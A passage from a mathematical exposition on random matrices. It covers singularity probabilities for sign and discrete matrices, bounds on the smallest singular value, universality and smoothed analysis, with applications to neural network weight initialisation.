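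The proof needs unequal probabilities to show that perpendicular vectors without special structure contribute less than equal pairs to the probability of a singular matrix. When n is large, a typical column contains each value in nearly its expected proportion, and any particular such column has probability close to e^(-Hn). Here H is the entropy of an entry, the average of −log of the probability of its value. The vectors without special structure contribute about e^(-Hn), up to a factor (1 + ε)^n that the method can't remove. In the example, e^(-H) is 0.543 and P(ξ = ξ′) is 0.58, so this contribution is exponentially smaller than that of equal pairs even with the extra factor. If all q values are equally likely, both quantities are 1/q. The factor (1 + ε)^n then exceeds n² for large n, and the error is bigger than the main term.

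### The sharp formula for signs

Hu, Song and Wu (2026), in *Sharp singularity asymptotics for discrete random matrices*, solved this remaining case. Let S be a fixed set of q real numbers, with q at least 2, and let the entries be independent and uniform on S. Then the probability that the matrix is singular is a_n(S), up to an error of order n^(1+ε)q^(-n) for any fixed ε > 0, where

a_n(S) = 2n P(ξ = 0)^n + n(n − 1)[q^(-n) + P(ξ = −ξ′)^n].

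Since a_n(S) is of order n²q^(-n), the error is smaller than the main term by a factor of almost n.

For S = {−1, 1}, zero is not a possible value, and two entries are opposite with probability 1/2. So a_n(S) = 2n(n − 1)2^(-n), which proves the conjectured (2 + o(1))n²2^(-n). For S = {−1, 0, 1}, an entry is zero with probability 1/3, and ξ = −ξ′ also has probability 1/3. The formula then gives

2n·3^(-n) + 2n(n − 1)3^(-n) = 2n²3^(-n).

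The proof keeps Tikhomirov's inversion of randomness but replaces his estimate for random coefficients with one that works down to scales of about n^(1+ε)q^(-n). Hu and colleagues average high powers of the concentration of a random sum, and let the power grow in proportion to n/log n. Their earlier argument used a fixed power and gave only the bound 2^(-n)exp(o(√(n/log n))) for signs. They worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop the growing powers and the counting arguments these powers require. The model also proposed a way to extend the proof from signs to arbitrary finite sets of real numbers.

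The table evaluates the successive bounds at n = 768, with the o(1) terms set to zero.

| Year | Source | Probability that a sign matrix is singular | At n = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kahn and colleagues | at most 0.999^n | 0.46 |
| 2004 | Tao and Vu | at most 0.939^n | 10^(-21) |
| 2007 | Tao and Vu | at most (3/4 + o(1))^n | 10^(-96) |
| 2009 | Bourgain and colleagues | at most (1/√2 + o(1))^n | 10^(-116) |
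| 2018 | Tikhomirov | (1/2 + o(1))^n | 10^(-231) |
| 2026 | Hu and colleagues | (2 + o(1))n²2^(-n) | 10^(-225) |

The last value is larger than the one above it because Tikhomirov's o(1) hides the factor 2n².

For tall matrices, Xie (2026) proved in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* that r random sign vectors of length n, with r at most n − 1, are linearly dependent with probability close to r(r − 1)2^(-n). Adding one output to a square layer with sign weights therefore makes it about four times less likely to lose full rank. The probability roughly halves because two equal rows no longer reduce the rank by themselves, and halves again because two equal columns must now agree in one more entry.

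Xie also showed that the span of up to n − 1 random sign vectors almost always contains only those sign vectors and their negatives. This settles a question about Hopfield networks, an early model of associative memory that stores patterns of signs. Under one standard storage rule, the network's lowest-energy states are exactly the sign vectors in the span of the stored patterns. Such a network can therefore store up to n − 1 random patterns, and its only lowest-energy states will almost always be those patterns and their negatives.

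### Layers with discrete weights

Suppose the weights of a square layer of width n are independent random signs, divided by √n to give them variance 1/n. The division does not affect whether the matrix is singular. The probability that it is singular is about 10^(-225) at width 768 and about 3 × 10^(-1226) at width 4,096. With ternary weights, uniform on −1, 0 and 1, the probability at width 768 is about 4 × 10^(-361). If such a layer is singular, the most likely reason is a simple duplication. When two columns are equal, for instance, the output depends on the two corresponding inputs only through their sum, so moving a signal from one input to the other doesn't change the output.

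Weights in ordinary number formats take many more values, usually with unequal probabilities, so the formula of Jain and colleagues applies. Even with very coarse rounding, the probability of a singular matrix is tiny. If we round Gaussian weights to the nearest whole standard deviation and cap them at four, a weight is zero with probability 0.383, and two weights are equal with probability 0.271. Zero rows and columns are therefore the most likely cause of singularity, and at width 768 they occur with probability about 1,536 × 0.383^768, or 10^(-317).

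A random square matrix of stored weights can therefore be singular, but only with exponentially small probability. This result assumes exact multiplication by the stored weights. Rounding the activations can still make different outputs equal.

All these formulas are asymptotic. The theorems give no explicit constants for their error terms, so the values at widths 768 and 4,096 are leading terms, not proven bounds. The rarity of four-row relations at these widths suggests that the leading terms are very accurate.

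The formulas also assume that the distribution stays fixed as n grows, up to an overall scale. If the share of nonzero weights shrinks with n, the matrix can easily be singular. In a 768 × 768 matrix where each weight is nonzero with probability 5 per cent, the expected number of zero rows and columns is about 10^(-14). At 1 per cent it is 0.68, and the matrix is singular at least about half the time. Song (2025), in *Singularity of biased discrete random matrices*, proved that zero rows and columns and equal pairs of rows or columns still determine the probability when the share of nonzero weights falls with n, as long as it stays above a constant times (log n)/n.

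Independence also matters, though some forms of dependence are harmless. *Sharp invertibility of random Bernoulli matrices* (Jain, Sah and Sawhney, 2020) shows that a random matrix of zeros and ones with exactly ⌊n/2⌋ ones in each row is singular with probability (1/2 + o(1))^n. But training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so none of these theorems applies to a trained binary or ternary layer.

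Even at initialisation, a computer's random numbers are not independent, since they all follow from one seed. A 64-bit seed allows at most 1.8 × 10^19 different matrices, so the probability that a randomly chosen seed gives a singular matrix is either zero or at least 5 × 10^(-20). It can't be 10^(-225), the figure for a 768 × 768 matrix of independent signs. If the generator's outputs behave like independent draws, the expected number of seeds that give a singular matrix of that size is about 10^(-206), so almost certainly no such seed exists.

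## Square matrices with general independent entries: why the smallest singular value is rarely tiny

In 2008, Rudelson and Vershynin, in *The Littlewood-Offord problem and invertibility of random matrices*, proved one bound on σ_min that covers Gaussian matrices, random signs and most other matrices with independent entries. Let A be an n × n matrix whose entries are independent draws from one subgaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then for every ε ≥ 0,

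P(σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2)) ≤ Cε + e^(-cn),

where the positive constants C and c depend on the entry distribution but not on n.

The term Cε has the same form as the Gaussian bound, in which C = 1. The exponential term allows for matrices that are singular or very nearly singular for arithmetic reasons, such as a sign matrix with two equal rows. It doesn't shrink with ε, so at ε = 0 the bound becomes e^(-cn), which limits the probability that A is singular. For random signs, He and Cheng have since shown that the bound holds with C = 1, as Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng conjectured in 2002.

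A variable ξ is subgaussian if some number B satisfies P(|ξ| > t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/B²) for all t > 0. The constants C and c depend only on B. To apply the theorem to a layer's initial weights, we divide them by their standard deviation. Gaussian weights then become standard Gaussians, and uniform weights become uniform between −√3 and √3. Gaussian weights truncated at two standard deviations then lie between −2.27 and 2.27. Every bounded variable is subgaussian, and the rescaled distributions don't depend on the width, so for each scheme the same C and c work at every width. With weights of variance 1/n, the theorem becomes P(σ_min ≤ ε/n) ≤ Cε + e^(-cn).

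For real-valued weights from these schemes, the exponential term is unnecessary. Tikhomirov recounts that the bound Cε holds without it if the entries have mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded density. The bound for weights rounded to finitely many values still needs the term.

### Vectors with few large coordinates

σ_min is the minimum of |Ax| over all unit vectors x. For one fixed x, the coordinates of Ax are independent with variance 1, so |Ax| is about √n, and the probability that it is much smaller is exponentially small. The minimum over all x is typically about n times smaller than √n, so the proof has to control infinitely many vectors at once.

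One tool for this is a net, a finite set of points such that every vector x under consideration is within distance h of one of them. The net point y nearest to x satisfies |Ay| ≤ |Ax| + hσ_max. For subgaussian entries, σ_max is at most a constant times √n, except with exponentially small probability. So if |Ax| and h are both small, |Ay| is small too, and it is enough to add up the probabilities that |Ay| is small over all points y in the net.

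When A has Gaussian entries, this argument works for sparse vectors but not for the whole sphere. For a fixed unit vector y, |Ay| ≤ √n/2 has probability at most 0.73^n, and σ_max is almost always below 3√n. With h = 1/12, a net for the unit sphere in k dimensions needs at most 36^k points. For the whole sphere, the bound on the sum of the probabilities is therefore 36^n × 0.73^n, which is far above 1 and so tells us nothing. For unit vectors with at most 1 per cent of their coordinates nonzero, the net is much smaller. There are at most e^(0.056n) ways to place the nonzero coordinates, and each placement needs at most 36^(n/100) net points, for a total of about 1.1^n. The sum of the probabilities is then at most about 0.8^n, so with probability exponentially close to 1, A stretches every such vector by a factor of at least √n/4.

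Rudelson and Vershynin call a unit vector compressible if it is within distance ρ of a vector with at most δn nonzero coordinates, for small constants δ and ρ, and incompressible otherwise. Moving a vector by ρ changes its image by at most ρσ_max, so the bound for sparse vectors extends to compressible ones with a smaller constant. In the Gaussian example, taking ρ = 1/24 still gives a lower bound of √n/10. The vector that A stretches least is therefore almost always incompressible.

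### Averaging over the columns

An incompressible vector x has at least δn coordinates of absolute value at least ρ/√n. If it had fewer, setting its smaller coordinates to zero would move x by at most ρ and leave a vector with fewer than δn nonzero coordinates, so x would be compressible.

As in the Gaussian case, let d_k be the distance from the k-th column of A to the span of the other columns, so that |Ax| ≥ |x_k|d_k for every k. Suppose that fewer than δn columns have d_k < ε. Then every incompressible vector x has a large coordinate x_k with d_k ≥ ε, so |Ax| ≥ ερ/√n.

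We still have to bound the probability that at least δn columns have d_k < ε. If each column has this property with probability p, the expected number of such columns is np. By Markov's inequality, the probability that there are at least δn of them is at most np/(δn) = p/δ. The union bound in the Gaussian argument gave np, so averaging replaces the factor n with the constant 1/δ. Some applications can tolerate the factor n. For example, *Extreme least singular values of random row submatrices with bounded-density subgaussian entries* (2026) uses the union bound over rows, because it needs only exponentially small values of σ_min.

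As before, the distance from a column X to the span of the others is at least |v·X|, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to the other columns and independent of X. The distribution of v·X was the same for every direction of v when the entries were Gaussian, but for other entries it depends on the direction.

### Sums with random signs

The Littlewood–Offord problem is to estimate how likely a sum a₁ξ₁ + … + a_nξ_n is to land in a short interval, given fixed coefficients a_k and independent random variables ξ_k. The small-ball probability at scale ε is the largest such probability over all intervals from u − ε to u + ε.

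Let the ξ_k be random signs. For the coefficient vector (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, the sum is 0 with probability 1/2 and ±√2 with probability 1/4 each, so the small-ball probability is at least 1/2 however small ε is. If the coefficient vector instead points in a uniformly random direction, all 2^n choices of signs almost surely give different sums. The sum is close to a Gaussian, and its small-ball probability is of order ε until ε becomes exponentially small.

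The vector (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2 is compressible, and by the earlier net argument, the normal vector v is almost never compressible. But incompressible vectors can also have large small-ball probabilities. In the earlier example of equal coefficients, the sum is 0 with probability about 0.8/√n for even n.

For a general incompressible vector, the central limit theorem bounds the small-ball probability by C(ε + n^(-1/2)). Combined with the averaging step, this proves a weaker version of the theorem, with C/√n in place of e^(-cn). To get the exponential term, Rudelson and Vershynin had to measure how much arithmetic structure a vector has.

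### The least common denominator

The smallest positive number we can multiply (3/5, 4/5) by to get a vector of integers is 5. The least common denominator, or LCD, extends this idea to vectors of real numbers by allowing a small error. In Tikhomirov's version, the LCD of a unit vector a is the infimum of all θ > 0 for which the distance from θa to the nearest integer vector is less than both γθ and α√n, where γ and α are small constants. The condition with γθ rules out small values of θ, for which θa is close to an integer vector only because it is close to zero.

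The table compares four coefficient vectors at n = 100, each scaled to length 1. The middle column gives the largest probability that the sum with random signs equals any one value.

| Coefficients before scaling | Largest probability of one value | LCD |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, …, 0 | 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| 1, 1, …, 1 | 0.08 | about 10 |
| 1, 2, …, 100 | 0.0014 | about 580 |
| random direction | 8 × 10^(-31) | typically exponential in n |

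For the three structured vectors, the probability is close to 1/LCD. In general, for a unit vector a and independent ξ_k from a fixed distribution that isn't constant, the small-ball probability at scale ε is at most

Cε + C/LCD(a) + 2e^(-cn).

The proof uses an inequality of Carl-Gustav Esseen, which bounds the small-ball probability at scale ε by a constant times ε times the integral of |φ(t)| over |t| ≤ 1/ε, where φ is the Fourier transform of the sum's distribution. For random signs, φ(t) is the product of the cosines cos(a_k t), so |φ(t)| can be close to 1 only if every a_k t is near a multiple of π, that is, if ta/π is near an integer vector. Apart from t near 0, this can't happen until t/π reaches the LCD. For smaller t/π, |φ(t)| is at most exp(−c·min(t², n)). The integral of this bound is at most a constant plus (2/ε)e^(-cn), and multiplying by ε gives Cε + Ce^(-cn). If ε is smaller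 than 1/LCD, we use the bound at scale 1/LCD instead, which gives the middle term.

### Why the normal vector has a large LCD

It remains to show that LCD(v) is at least e^(cn), except with exponentially small probability. The coordinates of v aren't independent, but v is perpendicular to n − 1 independent random columns. If A′ is the matrix with these columns as its rows, then A′v = 0. So it suffices to show that A′ sends no vector with a smaller LCD to zero.

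We have already excluded compressible vectors. *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (2008) shows that the LCD of an incompressible vector is at least of order √n. Such a vector has many coordinates of order 1/√n, so we have to multiply it by about √n before those coordinates come near nonzero integers.

For the rest, take the vectors whose LCD is between D and 2D, for some D between √n and e^(cn). In outline, with constants C that may differ from line to line:

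- Each of these vectors is within α√n/D of an integer vector divided by a number between D and 2D. The integer vectors involved have length of order D, so there are at most (CD/√n)^n of them. They give a net of that size.
- For a fixed x of this kind, each coordinate of A′x is a random sum with coefficients x. By the small-ball bound, it is at most t in absolute value with probability at most Ct, as long as t ≥ 1/D. Since the n − 1 coordinates are independent, |A′x| ≤ t√n has probability at most (Ct)^(n−1).
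- If A′v = 0, then the net point x nearest to v satisfies |A′x| ≤ σ_max·α√n/D, which corresponds to t of order α√n/D.

Multiplying the size of the net by the probability for each point gives about D(Cα)^(n−1). If α is small enough, this is below e^(-n) for every D up to e^(cn). An ordinary net for the sphere with the same spacing would have about (CD/(α√n))^n points. The extra factor α^(-n) would cancel the factor α^(n−1) in the bound, so the argument only works because few vectors have a given LCD.

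D doubles fewer than 2cn times between √n and e^(cn), so the total probability is still exponentially small. Hence LCD(v) is almost always exponentially large, and the probability that |v·X| ≤ ε is at most Cε + Ce^(-cn). Dividing this bound by δ in the averaging step and adding the exponentially small probability for compressible vectors proves the theorem.

### Heavier tails and unequal variances

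This proof uses subgaussian tails only to bound σ_max. If the entries are independent with variances at least 1 and fourth moments below a fixed constant, the central limit version of the argument still shows that σ_min is at least of order n^(-1/2) with probability as close to 1 as we like, but it doesn't give an exponentially small bound on the failure probability.

σ_max/√n converges to a limit exactly when the entries have a finite fourth moment, and with heavier tails σ_max can be much larger than √n. Livshyts, Tikhomirov and Vershynin (2019), in *The smallest singular value of inhomogeneous square random matrices*, report that Elizaveta Rebrova and Tikhomirov proved the full lower-tail bound for σ_min assuming only mean 0 and variance 1. So when the fourth moment is infinite, a large σ_max can make the condition number far larger than n without σ_min being unusually small.

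Livshyts and colleagues also removed the assumption that all entries have the same distribution. Their theorem requires only three conditions:

- The entries are independent.
- Their expected squares add up to at most Kn².
- No entry stays within distance 1 of a fixed value with probability above b, for some b < 1.

The bound Cε + 2e^(-cn) then holds with constants that depend only on K and b. The entries need not have mean zero. In a network, the theorem covers a layer whose weights have different variances in different positions, as long as the rescaled variances are neither too large in total nor too close to zero.

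The ordinary LCD fails in this setting. Suppose a has an exponentially large LCD and no zero coordinates, and let ξ_k be a random sign divided by √n·a_k. Then the sum of the a_kξ_k is a sum of random signs divided by √n, which is 0 with probability about 0.8/√n for even n. Livshyts and colleagues therefore defined a randomised LCD. They multiply each coefficient by the difference of two independent copies of its random variable, and ask for which θ the resulting vector, scaled by θ, is close to an integer vector on average.

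If the variances are spread more extremely, one can write the weight matrix as a random matrix multiplied by a fixed diagonal one. *On the smallest singular value of the product of random and deterministic matrices* (2026) studies such products with any fixed matrix, diagonal or not, and determines the scale that replaces n^(-1/2). The random entries must be independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded fourth moments.

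### Some dependence between entries

The argument requires a column (or row) that is still random once the others are known, but the entries within it need not be independent. Yu (2026), in *The smallest singular value of signed random combinatorial matrices*, proves the same bound, with an exponentially small error, for matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 whose rows are independent and each contain exactly n/2 zeros. The bound also holds for a different fixed number of zeros per row, provided the zeros and the nonzero entries each make up at least a fixed share of the row. PyTorch's sparse initialiser imposes a similar constraint on columns, though its nonzero weights are Gaussian.

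Other models also fix the column sums. In a matrix of zeros and ones where every row and every column has exactly d ones, any n − 1 columns determine the last, so its distance from their span is not random once they are fixed. As Tikhomirov describes, Nicholas Cook solved this by fixing n − 2 columns and only the sum of the other two. In each row where that sum is 1, either column could contain the 1, which leaves enough randomness for a distance argument. For such matrices, Yu recounts a bound of the same form as Rudelson and Vershynin's when d and n − d are both at least a fixed fraction of n.

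With continuous distributions, even independent rows may be unnecessary. *On the Smallest Singular Value of Log-Concave Random Matrices* (Livshyts, Fernandez and Mui, 2025) proves sharp lower-tail bounds for square matrices whose n² entries have a joint density with a concave logarithm, provided that each entry has variance 1 and flipping the sign of any entry leaves the joint distribution unchanged. One example is a suitably scaled matrix drawn uniformly from a ball in n²-dimensional space.

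### A fixed matrix plus noise

Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why some algorithms with poor worst-case performance work well in practice. Real data usually contain noise, so they studied a fixed input plus a small random perturbation. For matrices, this means bounding σ_min(M + N), where M is fixed and N is random.

Let the entries of N be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Sankar, Spielman and Teng (2006), in *Smoothed Analysis of the Condition Numbers and Growth Factors of Matrices*, proved that for every M,

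P(σ_min(M + N) ≤ εs n^(-1/2)) ≤ 2.35ε.

Jain, Sah and Sawhney (2020) note in *On the smoothed analysis of the smallest singular value with discrete noise* that Jess Banks and colleagues later reduced the constant from 2.35 to 1, the best possible value. The bound is the same even if M is singular or enormous.

The proof considers how far the inverse of M + N stretches a fixed unit vector w. After a rotation that takes w to the first coordinate axis, this stretch is one over the distance from the first row to the span of the others. The distance is the absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation s. The Gaussian's mean depends on M, but moving it away from zero only makes values near zero less likely. So for any fixed w, the stretch exceeds x with probability at most 0.8/(xs). Suppose instead that w is random. Its component along the direction that the inverse stretches most is typically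 of order 1/√n. So if the inverse stretches that direction by a very large factor, it also stretches a random w by a large factor with constant probability. Averaging over directions avoids a union bound, just as averaging over columns did.

For other kinds of noise, M can matter. Tao and Vu (2008), in *Smooth analysis of the condition number and the least singular value*, tried to extend the Gaussian bound and found a counterexample with random signs. For n = 4, the fixed matrix M in their example has rows (0, 0, 0, 0), (L, 0, 0, L), (0, L, 0, L) and (0, 0, L, L), where L is large. The same pattern works for every even n. After adding random signs, a unit vector perpendicular to every row except the first must be very close to ±(1, …, 1, −1)/√n, because the terms with L dominate. The first row contains only random signs, so its dot product with (1, …, 1, −1) is zero with probability about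 0.8/√n. Tao and Vu deduced that σ_min is at most of order n/L with probability at least of order n^(-1/2).

If L = n^10, sign noise thus makes σ_min as small as n^(-9), up to a constant, with probability of order n^(-1/2). With Gaussian noise, the probability that σ_min ≤ n^(-9) is at most n^(-8.5). The large fixed part gives the normal vector an arithmetic pattern that a purely random matrix almost never produces.

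Jain and colleagues describe an even simpler example due to Mark Rudelson. Let M be diagonal with L in every position except the last, which is zero, and let each entry of the noise matrix N be 0 with probability 1/2 and ±1 otherwise. The last diagonal entry of M + N is 0 half the time, and when it is, σ_min is at most of order √n/L.

Tao and Vu also proved that if the noise entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and the largest singular value of M is at most a power of n, then σ_min is very likely to be at least some negative power of n. The exponent depends on the bound on M's largest singular value and on the acceptable probability of failure. For subgaussian noise with variance 1, Jain and colleagues showed that the full bound Cε + 2e^(-cn) still holds if at least a fixed share of the singular values of M are of order √n or smaller. This covers every low-rank M, however large its entries.

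Both counterexamples need noise that takes single values with positive probability. As Jain and colleagues recount, Tikhomirov proved a bound of the form Cε for any M when the rows of the noise are independent, with mean zero, uncorrelated entries of variance 1 and a joint density whose logarithm is concave. Rescaled uniform and truncated Gaussian weights satisfy these conditions, so for the standard initialisation schemes in real arithmetic, the bound holds for every fixed M. Tikhomirov's survey lists as an open problem whether a bounded density alone is enough.

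### A linear residual layer

A residual layer adds its input to its output, so without an activation or a bias it maps x to x + Wx. Its matrix is I + W, a fixed identity matrix plus noise. Let the weights in W be Gaussian with variance τ²/n. The Gaussian bound with constant 1 gives P(σ_min(I + W) ≤ ετ/n) ≤ ε for every τ > 0. When τ is below 1/2, using the fact that the fixed matrix is the identity gives a far better bound. Since σ_max(W) is close to 2τ, σ_min(I + W) is at least about 1 − 2τ.

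Hu, Song and Wu (2026), in *Least singular values of Gaussian matrices with deterministic shifts*, found how the fixed part determines the expected σ_min, up to constant factors. Let G have standard Gaussian entries, and let d₁ ≤ … ≤ d_n be the singular values of M. Let r be the positive solution of

1/r + Σ 1/(d_i² + r) = 1.

Then the expected value of σ_min(M + G) is of order r^(-1/2), plus a second term if Δ = 1 − Σ 1/d_i² is positive. This term is Δ times the smaller of d₁ and √Δ/(Σ 1/d_i⁴)^(1/2). For M = 0, the equation gives r = n + 1, and hence the usual n^(-1/2). Any other M gives a smaller r. So, up to a constant factor, adding a fixed matrix never reduces the expected σ_min, though it can greatly increase it.

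For the residual layer, I + W = (τ/√n)(G + M), where G is a standard Gaussian matrix and M = (√n/τ)I. All the d_i equal √n/τ, so Δ = 1 − τ². If τ < 1, the second term dominates, and the expected value of σ_min(I + W) doesn't shrink with the width. If τ = 1, the second term vanishes and r is about √n, so σ_min is of order n^(-3/4). If τ > 1, r is proportional to n and σ_min is of order 1/n, as it is without the identity.

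Cipolloni, Erdős and Schröder (2019), in *Optimal Lower Bound on the Least Singular Value of the Shifted Ginibre Ensemble*, analysed this transition in more detail. For τ < 1, the limit of σ_min follows from a cubic equation for the limiting distribution of the singular values. The table gives these limits and the orders of magnitude for τ ≥ 1.

| τ | Variance of the weights | σ_min(I + W) | At n = 4,096 |
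|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01/n | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.58 | 1/(3n), as in PyTorch's default | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.81/n | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 1/n, as in Glorot's scheme | order n^(-3/4) | order 0.002 |
| 1.41 | 2/n, as in He's scheme | order 1/n | order 0.0002 |

With PyTorch's default variance, adding the identity raises σ_min from order 1/n to a constant, and the condition number falls from order n to about 6.5. At variance 1/n, adding the identity raises σ_min only by a factor of order n^(1/4), which is 8 at this width. At variance 2/n, it does not change the order of magnitude of σ_min.

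With sign weights, I + W is also unlikely to be nearly singular, despite Tao and Vu's counterexample. Rescaling the noise to variance 1 turns the identity into (√n/τ)I, whose singular values are of order √n for any fixed τ. The theorem of Jain and colleagues therefore applies, and the probability that σ_min(I + W) ≤ ε/n is at most Cε + 2e^(-cn), with constants that also depend on τ.

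## Universality: one limiting distribution for all entry distributions

For small matrices, the distribution of σ_min depends heavily on the entries. A 2 × 2 matrix of random signs is singular half the time. Otherwise its rows are perpendicular and √n σ_min equals 2. With Gaussian entries, √n σ_min can take any positive value. As n grows, this difference disappears. In *Random Matrices*, Tao and Vu proved that √n σ_min has the same limiting distribution for every entry distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and enough finite moments. Mathematicians call this universality. The central limit theorem is the best-known example, since a sum of many independent variables is close to Gaussian for a wide range of term distributions.

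The theorem gives, for every t > 0,

P(√n σ_min ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−t − t²/2) + O(n^(-c)).

The main term is Edelman's law for Gaussian entries. The error term O(n^(-c)) is at most a constant times n^(-c), where c is positive and the same for all entry distributions. The constant depends on the entry distribution but not on t.

The moment condition is that the average of |ξ|^C₀ is finite, where ξ is an entry and C₀ is a large constant. C₀ = 10,000 is enough. Tao and Vu did not try to minimise C₀ and expected that a much smaller value would work. Subgaussian variables have finite moments of every order, so the theorem covers random signs and all the usual initial weights.

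### From a large matrix to a small Gaussian one

Edelman's joint density is not available for most other entry distributions, so Tao and Vu used property testing, the computer science idea of estimating a feature of a large object from a small random sample. They applied it to the inverse matrix A⁻¹, whose largest singular value is 1/σ_min(A).

Let R₁, …, R_n be the rows of A⁻¹. For a unit vector w, |A⁻¹w|² is the sum of the n terms (R_i·w)². We can estimate the sum by picking s rows at random, adding their terms and multiplying by n/s. If all the rows have length of order 1, the error is at most of order n/√s for every w at once. The largest value of |A⁻¹w|² is of order n, so a fairly small sample estimates it well.

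The estimate could fail if a few rows were much longer than the rest. The length of R_i is 1/d_i, where d_i is the distance from the i-th column of A to the span of the others, so Tao and Vu had to show that none of these distances is very small. As in the Gaussian case, adding up n separate probabilities gives too weak a bound, but the distances tend to be small together. Tao and Vu proved an inequality that bounds any one distance from below in terms of a few others, so it is enough to add up the probabilities for those few.

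The next step relates the sampled rows to A itself. Suppose the sample is R₁, …, R_s, and let X₁, …, X_n be the columns of A. The vectors perpendicular to X_{s+1}, …, X_n form a space V of dimension s. Project X₁, …, X_s onto V and write the results in coordinates, as the columns of an s × s matrix M. Since R_i·X_j is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, the sampled rows lie in V, and in the same coordinates they are the rows of M⁻¹. The largest singular value of the sample is therefore 1/σ_min(M), and the sampling estimate becomes

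√n σ_min(A) ≈ √s σ_min(M).

Each entry of M is the dot product of a column X_i with a unit vector in V. This vector depends only on the other n − s columns, so once those are fixed, the entry is a sum of n independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the entry is nearly Gaussian unless one term dominates. If the unit vector were (1, 0, …, 0), for example, the entry of M would be an entry of A, which could be a random sign. Tao and Vu showed that with overwhelming probability no unit vector in V has a coordinate larger than n^(-1/20). They then used a version of the central limit theorem that applies to all s² entries jointly. Its error grows like a power of s, so s has to be a small power of n.

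M is therefore close to an s × s Gaussian matrix, whatever the distribution of A's entries. If A is Gaussian, M is exactly Gaussian by rotation invariance. So √n σ_min has nearly the same distribution for general A as for Gaussian A. By itself, this argument would show that some universal limit exists without needing a formula for it, and Edelman's theorem identifies the limit.

The same method gives several related results:

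- The k smallest singular values have a universal joint distribution, for any fixed k and even for k growing like a small power of n.
- σ_min also has a universal limit for matrices with a fixed number of extra rows or columns.
- The entries can have different distributions in different positions, as long as they are independent, have mean 0 and variance 1, and satisfy a common moment bound.

Tao and Vu illustrated the last result with 1,000 matrices of size 100 × 100. Some entries were random signs (±1), and the others were zero with probability 1/2 or 3/4, with larger nonzero values to keep the variance at 1.

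### How large the error is

The constants in the proof are far too weak to give a useful bound for any matrix of practical size. With C₀ = 10,000, the sample size is n^0.05 rounded down, which is 1 for every n below about a million. One error term is of order n^(-1/10,000), so halving it would require multiplying n by 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits.

The agreement is much better in Tao and Vu's simulations. At n = 100, the curves for random signs and Gaussians overlap completely, with a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points.

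Even a much smaller polynomial error would be too large for the theorem to give sharp bounds on rare events. When ε = n^(-10), the main term in the theorem is about n^(-10). An error of order n^(-c) with a small c is far larger, so the theorem shows only that the probability is at most of order n^(-c). If we replaced a random matrix by the zero matrix with probability n^(-c), the same estimate would hold with a larger constant, but the new matrix would be singular far more often than a matrix of random signs.

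Such events matter when there are many layers or when a nearly singular layer would cause serious problems. At width 4,096, a Gaussian layer has σ_min below 10⁻⁹ with probability about four in a million. To extend this estimate to other weight distributions, we need a theorem whose error is small compared with that probability.

### The Spielman–Teng conjecture

Spielman and Teng (2002), in *Smoothed analysis of algorithms*, proposed studying numerical algorithms in two steps. The first step is to bound the running time in terms of the condition number. For the conjugate gradient method, for example, the number of iterations needed is proportional to the square root of the condition number. The second step is to show that a slight random perturbation of any input is unlikely to have a large condition number. Rare events are central to smoothed analysis because a very large condition number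 can greatly increase the average running time even if it is rare.

Their early results used Gaussian noise. As Tao and Vu recount, Spielman asked them whether the analysis could be repeated with discrete noise, such as random signs. The 2002 survey contains a precise conjecture for a matrix made entirely of random signs: there is a constant c > 0 such that for every ε ≥ 0,

P(σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2)) ≤ ε + e^(-cn).

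This is the exact Gaussian bound plus an allowance for singular matrices. Rudelson and Vershynin's theorem gives it with Cε in place of ε. Universality gives the constant 1, but only when ε is larger than n^(−c) for some small c > 0, because in that range the limiting probability is below ε by about ε³/3, which is more than the error in Tao and Vu's theorem. For smaller ε that are not exponentially small, it remained open whether the constant could be 1.

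### Exponentially small scales

Sah, Sahasrabudhe and Sawhney (2024), in *On the Spielman-Teng conjecture*, closed most of this gap. They proved that for every subgaussian entry distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every ε ≥ 0,

P(σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2)) = (1 + o(1)) P(σ_min(G) ≤ ε n^(-1/2)) + O(e^(-cn)),

where G is a Gaussian matrix of the same size. For small ε, the right-hand side is (1 + o(1))ε plus the exponential term. The error is now relative to the probability, so the estimate stays accurate for events as rare as e^(-cn/2).

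Rudelson and Vershynin's averaging over columns loses a constant factor, so it can't give the constant 1. Sah and colleagues used an almost exact formula for σ_min in terms of the last row. Let A* be the matrix A without its last row X, let v be a unit vector perpendicular to the rows of A*, and let ℓ = v·X. Then A sends v to a vector whose only nonzero coordinate is ℓ, so σ_min ≤ |ℓ|. But |ℓ| is typically of order 1, about √n times larger than σ_min.

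A slightly tilted vector does better. Let v₁, …, v_{n−1} be the unit vectors that A* stretches by its singular values s₁, …, s_{n−1}, and let y_i = v_i·X. If we add a_iv_i to v for each i, the image has squared length

Σ a_i²s_i² + (ℓ + Σ a_iy_i)².

The tilt creates small outputs in the first n − 1 coordinates but can cancel most of the last one. The best choice of the a_i reduces the length of the image to |ℓ|/χ, where

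χ² = 1 + Σ y_i²/s_i².

The tilted vector is slightly longer than 1, but when σ_min is very small the difference is negligible, unless A* also has an unusually small singular value. That exception is rare enough to ignore. So the event σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2) is almost the same as

|ℓ| ≤ ε n^(-1/2) χ.

The correction term χ is hard to control because it depends on the same row as ℓ. It is typically of order √n, but χ/√n does not converge to a constant as n grows. However, the r-th smallest singular value of A* is about r/√n, so the corresponding term of χ² is about n/r². The first few terms therefore dominate, and Sah and colleagues keep only about √(log n) of them. Most of the proof justifies this step. It has to show that the probability that σ_min is tiny and the approximation fails is small compared with ε. Showing that the approximation usually works isn't enough, because the matrices with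 a tiny σ_min might be exactly the ones where it fails.

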